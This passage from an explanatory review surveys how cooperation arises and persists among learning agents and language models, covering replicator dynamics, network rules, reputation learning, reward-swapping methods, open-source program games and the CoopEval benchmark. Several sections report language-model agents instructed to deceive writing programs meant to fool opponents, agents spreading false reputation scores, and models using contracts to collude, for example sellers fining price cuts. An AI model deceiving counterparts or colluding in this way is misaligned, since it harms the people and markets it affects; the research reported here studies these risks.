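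The nine models cooperated at very different rates under identical incentives. Llama models modified to alter their alignment training also behaved differently from the originals. Training therefore affects cooperation even when nobody copies successful agents. The modifications may also have changed the models' abilities, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trained values.

Llama 4, the model that best matched the human results, reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and the agents in 29%. But people varied much more from one another, with a standard deviation in individual cooperation rates of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the agents.

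The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from humans. On the grid, the clearest difference came after a defection, when the relationship between the neighbours' cooperation and an agent's next move was the reverse of that in the human data. Selection acts on such responses because they determine how much a defector earns, so two populations with the same average level of cooperation could evolve in different directions.

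Researchers could isolate the effect of selection by comparing copying successful agents with copying agents at random. In the two-player benchmark, if attitudes started with equal shares and agents were copied at random, the aggressive attitude would take over in a third of runs, compared with an average of 13% under selection for the four newer models. That difference measures the effect of selection on attitudes, but the strategies themselves stay fixed during selection.

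In a stronger test, models would write new strategies in every generation after reading those of the agents chosen for copying. Researchers would not prompt the models to adopt any particular attitude, and would run the test in both a repeated game and a game where partners meet only once.

| Game and copying rule | If selection drives cooperation | If training drives cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game, copy high earners | Cooperation rises | Cooperation starts high or rises |
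| Repeated game, copy at random | Cooperation doesn't rise consistently | The result is the same as when copying high earners |
| Single meetings, copy high earners | Cooperation falls | Cooperation stays high |

Both causes could operate at once. Copying high earners would then increase cooperation in the repeated game more than copying at random would. To separate trained values from knowledge of game theory, researchers could run the same test on a model before and after its alignment training, using unfamiliar games as well as the prisoner's dilemma. The same program would have to translate all the strategies into code, so that differences in programming skill weren't mistaken for differences in cooperation.

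## Which arrangements keep cooperation going among learning agents?

Cooperation can last among learning agents if cooperators receive enough extra help or payment to make up for what they give up by cooperating. An arrangement can do this by changing who meets whom, what agents know about each other, or what they earn. In the most direct comparison so far, contracts and trusted mediators worked best for a mixed group of language models, but repeated play did about as well once selection had removed the weaker models. Most of these arrangements fail if agents can lie or ignore the rules.

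### Meeting one's own kind

When agents meet at random, cooperators and defectors receive equal help. Assortment means that agents meet their own kind more often than chance would predict. Suppose that with probability q an agent meets a partner who uses the same strategy, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. If a share x of agents cooperates, a cooperator receives help with probability q + (1 − q)x and a defector with probability (1 − q)x. The difference is q, whatever the value of x, so cooperation spreads if

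qb > c

With b = 3 and c = 1, q must be above one third for cooperators to spread. At q = 0.4, they grow from 1% to 99% of the population in about 46 units of time under the replicator equation. Unlike tit for tat, they need no minimum share to spread, because they often meet one another even when they are rare.

Nowak lists five mechanisms through which natural selection can lead to cooperation. Each has a simple rule that requires some quantity to exceed c/b.

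| Mechanism | Quantity that must exceed c/b | What this requires when b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Relatedness between giver and recipient | Siblings (1/2) qualify, cousins (1/8) don't |
| Direct reciprocity | Chance of another round, δ | δ above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | Chance of knowing a partner's reputation | Agents know more than a third of reputations |
| Network reciprocity | 1/k, where k is the number of neighbours | Two neighbours at most |
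| Group selection | 1/(1 + n/m), for m groups of at most n members | n less than twice m |

Kin selection has the same formula as assortment, with relatedness in place of q. For direct and indirect reciprocity, the rule ensures that established cooperators can resist defectors, but not that rare cooperators can spread.

Learning agents can create assortment themselves by choosing their partners. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) placed Q-learners on a grid where each had four neighbours. Each agent had one neural network for deciding whether to cooperate and another for deciding which neighbours to play. Two neighbours played only if both agreed. The agents learned to recognise defectors and prefer cooperators, so cooperators formed clusters, and the population cooperated more than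 a population whose agents copied successful neighbours.

Cooperation in this experiment did not depend on punishing defectors, but the conditions were favourable. An exploited cooperator earned nothing, the same as an agent that refused to play, whereas in the donation game an exploited cooperator loses c. The agents also learned from a score that compared their own payoff with the population's average payoff for the other move. To provide that average, someone would have to collect the payoffs and report them honestly.

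### Why sparse networks help

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) introduced the network rule, b/c > k, which Su and colleagues extended to changing games. The rule applies when a dead agent's neighbours compete to fill its place, a process called death-birth updating. It also assumes weak selection and a population of fixed size, much larger than k.

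When a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, because offspring settle beside their parents. The cooperator gains an extra b from that neighbour but loses kc by helping all k of its own neighbours, so it has the advantage if b > kc. One extra cooperator among k neighbours is equivalent to an assortment of q = 1/k, so the network rule is a special case of qb > c.

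The rule depends heavily on how agents replace one another. Under birth-death updating, an agent reproduces in proportion to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, found that weak selection then never favours cooperation, however the cooperators are arranged. An agent's main rivals here are the neighbours it helps. Under death-birth updating, agents competing for an empty place are usually two steps apart, so less of their help goes to direct competitors.

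Real networks also have ties of unequal strength. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, extended the analysis to networks where every agent has the same total strength of ties. The "effective degree", or effective number of neighbours per agent, then captures the network's influence.

Cooperation in a sparse network needs no enforcer, but agents have to give up potentially useful contacts. If agents can add ties freely, the network may become too dense to support cooperation, as in Akçay's model. But agents can adjust their ties in ways that protect cooperation, as the title of *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* suggests.

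### What learners know about their opponents

The network rule describes agents that copy one another. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) instead examined networks of 32 deep Q-learners, each of which learned only from its own rewards. The benefit of help was five times its cost. Agents played randomly chosen neighbours and could see only the opponent's previous action, which might have been towards a different agent.

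Denser networks again led to more defection. When each pair of agents had more than a 20% chance of being linked, which gives about six neighbours each, most populations ended in complete mutual defection. Son and colleagues explain that an agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy several times in a row, so it gets less consistent feedback about whether cooperating benefits it. This has much the same effect as giving less weight to the future.

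Mutual defection also depended on how the links were arranged. In another type of network, Son and colleagues kept the average at four neighbours but rewired some links at random, creating shortcuts. Mutual defection stayed below 60% when the average distance between agents was more than 3.5 steps, but exceeded 90% in some networks where it was below 3. They attribute this to defection spreading faster along shorter paths. The network rule wouldn't explain this difference because it includes only the number of neighbours.

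Son and colleagues then let agents choose partners from the whole population. Agents could see an opponent's last 1, 5 or 10 actions, and some could also see its identity. Each setting had 20 runs. When agents could see identities but only one past action, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions. When they could see identities and 5 or 10 past actions, it rose above 50% and was no longer clearly different from the level without identities.

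Recognising opponents makes cooperation harder, even though reciprocity usually depends on recognition, because a cooperator then has more to learn than a defector. Few agents choose to play with a defector, so it mostly meets partners it has selected and only needs to learn how to exploit them. A cooperator must learn separately to retaliate against each agent that exploits it, and many agents choose to play with it. A longer record lets the cooperator apply what it has learned about one defector to others that behave similarly.

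When agents couldn't see identities, a longer record of past actions delayed cooperation without clearly changing its final level. Cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds when one action was visible, but peaked at around 100,000 rounds when 5 or 10 were. A defector that sees only one cooperative action can't tell whether the opponent would retaliate, so it sometimes picks a retaliator and gets punished. A longer record helps it find agents that cooperate with everyone.

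In these experiments, every agent had an accurate record of past actions without spending effort or resources on it. In practice, someone would have to observe the actions, store them, and prevent defectors from erasing their past or returning under a new name.

### Learning a reputation

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can still share what they know. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces COOPER, a method in which agents learn simultaneously how to judge others and how to act on those judgements. Each agent gives every other agent a private score between −1 and 1, starting at 0.

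A COOPER agent first combines its own scores with its neighbours' scores, a step Song and colleagues call gossip. It then decides whether to cooperate, and afterwards updates its partner's score using their last two interactions. Nobody tells the agents which scores are good or how to assign them. They learn mainly from their rewards in the game, although training also discourages them from straying too far from their neighbours' average opinion.

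In groups of ten that all used the method, agents learned to cooperate even when helping took 0.3 from the giver and gave the recipient 0.5. At those payoffs, Nowak's rule for indirect reciprocity requires an agent to know a partner's reputation more than 60% of the time. Cooperation was highest in networks with a few well-connected hubs and lowest when every agent was connected to every other.

Song and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Cooperation dropped sharply without gossip, because each agent could learn only from its own interactions. When they removed the update from direct experience, agents passed opinions around without any new evidence about how anyone behaved, and cooperation never emerged.

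A single COOPER agent could also change a group that had settled on defection. The other nine agents defected unless a partner's reputation was above 0.5. The newcomer learned to cooperate until its reputation passed that level, and the others then cooperated with it. It raised their reputations in return, so they began to cooperate with one another too. In a group that included unconditional cooperators, however, it learned to help them slightly less, without exploiting them so consistently that its own reputation suffered.

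The judgements the agents learn may not resemble familiar norms. In fully connected groups, COOPER agents tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate after mutual defection. This is almost the reverse of tit for tat, and a newcomer that always defects could exploit it. In the Coin Game, the gain over earlier methods was modest.

Reputation replaces a central enforcer with the agents' own judgements, but it requires communication and honest reporting. An agent that spreads false reputation scores could protect its allies or isolate a rival.

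How a method uses reputation also matters. Song and colleagues point out that the better an agent's reputation, the more strongly one earlier method discourages it from helping. The method multiplies an agent's reward by a number that grows with its reputation, so a well-regarded agent learns from the full loss when someone exploits it, while an agent with a neutral reputation learns from only half the loss.

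### Rewards that adjust to the stakes

A designer can change the rewards agents learn from instead of relying on what the agents know. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, DRIVE, in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. When an agent's latest reward is at least as good as expected, the agent reports it to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the result. The agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and the neighbour makes the opposite adjustment to its own.

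Suppose a defector keeps exploiting a cooperator in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. The defector reports 3, and the cooperator, whose average payoff is −1, replies with −4. The defector then learns from a reward of 3 − 4 = −1, and the cooperator learns from −1 + 4 = 3. This swaps their payoffs but leaves the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection unchanged.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
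|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 3 |
| Player defects | −1 | 0 |

Cooperation is now the best reply to either move. This stays true if every payoff is multiplied by ten, because the differences between payoffs grow by the same factor.

An earlier method called MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value, doesn't adjust in this way. With a token worth 1, an agent facing a cooperator gets 4 in this game by cooperating and 2 by defecting. If all the game's payoffs rise tenfold and the token stays at 1, the agent gets 22 by cooperating and 29 by defecting.

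Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game and a game where twelve agents harvest apples that may stop growing back. They ran each experiment 20 times and changed the size of the rewards during training. DRIVE maintained cooperation, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. MATE performed about as well as DRIVE when rewards were fixed, but much worse in nearly every test where they changed.

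The tests scaled all payoffs together, so the ratio of benefit to cost stayed the same. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, cooperation collapsed because cost rose faster than benefit. Swapping the payoffs would in principle prevent that collapse too, since cooperation remains the best reply in the payoff table whenever the benefit b is greater than the cost c.

But DRIVE depends on agents following it. It changes the reward an agent learns from, not what the agent collects from the game, so the defector in the example still collects 3. If users copied whichever agents collected most, an agent that ignored the adjustments could spread. A defector could also avoid the penalty by not reporting its reward. Altmann and colleagues think this would give it no stable advantage, because it would also lose the benefits of the exchange. They accept that false replies could impose unjustified penalties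 and undermine cooperation. If no agent follows the protocol, they all learn independently, as they would without DRIVE.

The method also requires messages at every step, and their number grows in proportion to the number of neighbours.

### Programs that read one another

Agents can commit to cooperation by letting others inspect the code that will choose their moves. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input. Suppose a program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Two players who submit it earn 2 each in a single donation game. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the switcher earns at most 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the players never meet again. However, the program would also defect against a cooperative program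 written slightly differently.

More flexible programs have to work out what unfamiliar code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested language models on this by asking them to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with random characters.

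Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs for ten successive matches of ten rounds each. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped.

The researchers put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every mixed starting point. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting shares. Being able to read code therefore didn't guarantee that cooperative agents would win.

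Reading code may not have been the main cause of cooperation either. The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they relied more on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and closer to tit for tat, which works without reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learners that were transparent to each other failed to reach cooperative equilibria.

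Someone must guarantee that the program an agent shows is the one that runs. Openness can also hurt a negotiating agent, because its code may reveal the highest price it would accept. Code can also mislead, though only the agents instructed to deceive regularly wrote programs designed mainly to fool the reader.

### Comparing arrangements across language models

Most studies test one arrangement in one or two games, so it is hard to say which arrangement works best. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements using the same language models in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game, in which one player can invest and the other decides whether to share the return.

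Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini both with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and tested every combination of models three times. Newer versions have since replaced these models.

Two of the arrangements were repetition and reputation. Under repetition, each round had a 0.8 probability of being followed by another. Under reputation, agents changed partners but could see a partner's recent history. Another arrangement was mediation, in which players can let a mediator choose for them, following a plan everyone knows in advance. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Under that plan, delegating is never worse than choosing for oneself.

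The last arrangement was a contract that transfers payments between players. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a contract could make a defector pay 1.5 to a partner who cooperates. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1.5 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 0.5 instead of −1. Cooperation is therefore the best reply whether the partner cooperates or defects. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

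In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after replicator dynamics.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, also the history of past partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
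| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half its decisions in most of the games, and selection drove it out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection instead increased cooperation to nearly the maximum.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these arrangements can support full cooperation among rational players, though repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of further rounds. The differences in the table therefore depend largely on how well the models used the arrangements. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a good mediator, which helps explain why contracts did better before selection. Contracts were harder to design in some games. In the trust game, contracts from models other than Claude made cooperation the rational choice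 only 50% to 67% of the time.

Reputation worked poorly because the models didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. Knowing about a partner's earlier partners should help an agent tell selfish defection from justified punishment, but this information made cooperation rarer. Unlike the COOPER agents, these language models hadn't trained together on how to judge one another and had to interpret a written history without that training.

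### Who survives under contracts

The public goods game shows how much selection can change the models' ranking. Each player earns 1 if everybody defects and 1.5 if everybody contributes. When all models were equally common and contracts were available, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 and Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.64. They could earn more than 1.5 because other players paid them. Claude averaged 0.85, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

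In the run presented in detail, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff but later died out. GPT-4o and Gemini with reasoning also died out, while Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini without reasoning remained. Qwen's early success had depended on the mix of opponents it faced, and selection then changed that mix.

However, Claude didn't survive reliably. Averaged over the three repetitions, GPT-5.2 and Gemini without reasoning earned almost exactly 1.5 against the final population. Claude earned 1.15, and its results varied widely between repetitions.

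These results come from selection among six fixed competitors, so the near-perfect scores don't show that cooperation would survive an agent trained to find loopholes in contracts. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

The benchmark also treats enforcement as free. A real mediator must carry out its published plan, and a contract needs someone who can collect from a player who refuses to pay. In the donation game above, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 more than mutual defection, so a fee of more than 2 per player would wipe out the gain. Repetition needs no third party, which makes its score of 0.99 after selection particularly encouraging. But it needs partners who keep meeting, and it started from much less cooperation than contracts did.

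Stronger enforcement can also make harmful cooperation last longer. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents could use these arrangements to collude. For example, two sellers could sign a contract that fines whichever one cuts its price.
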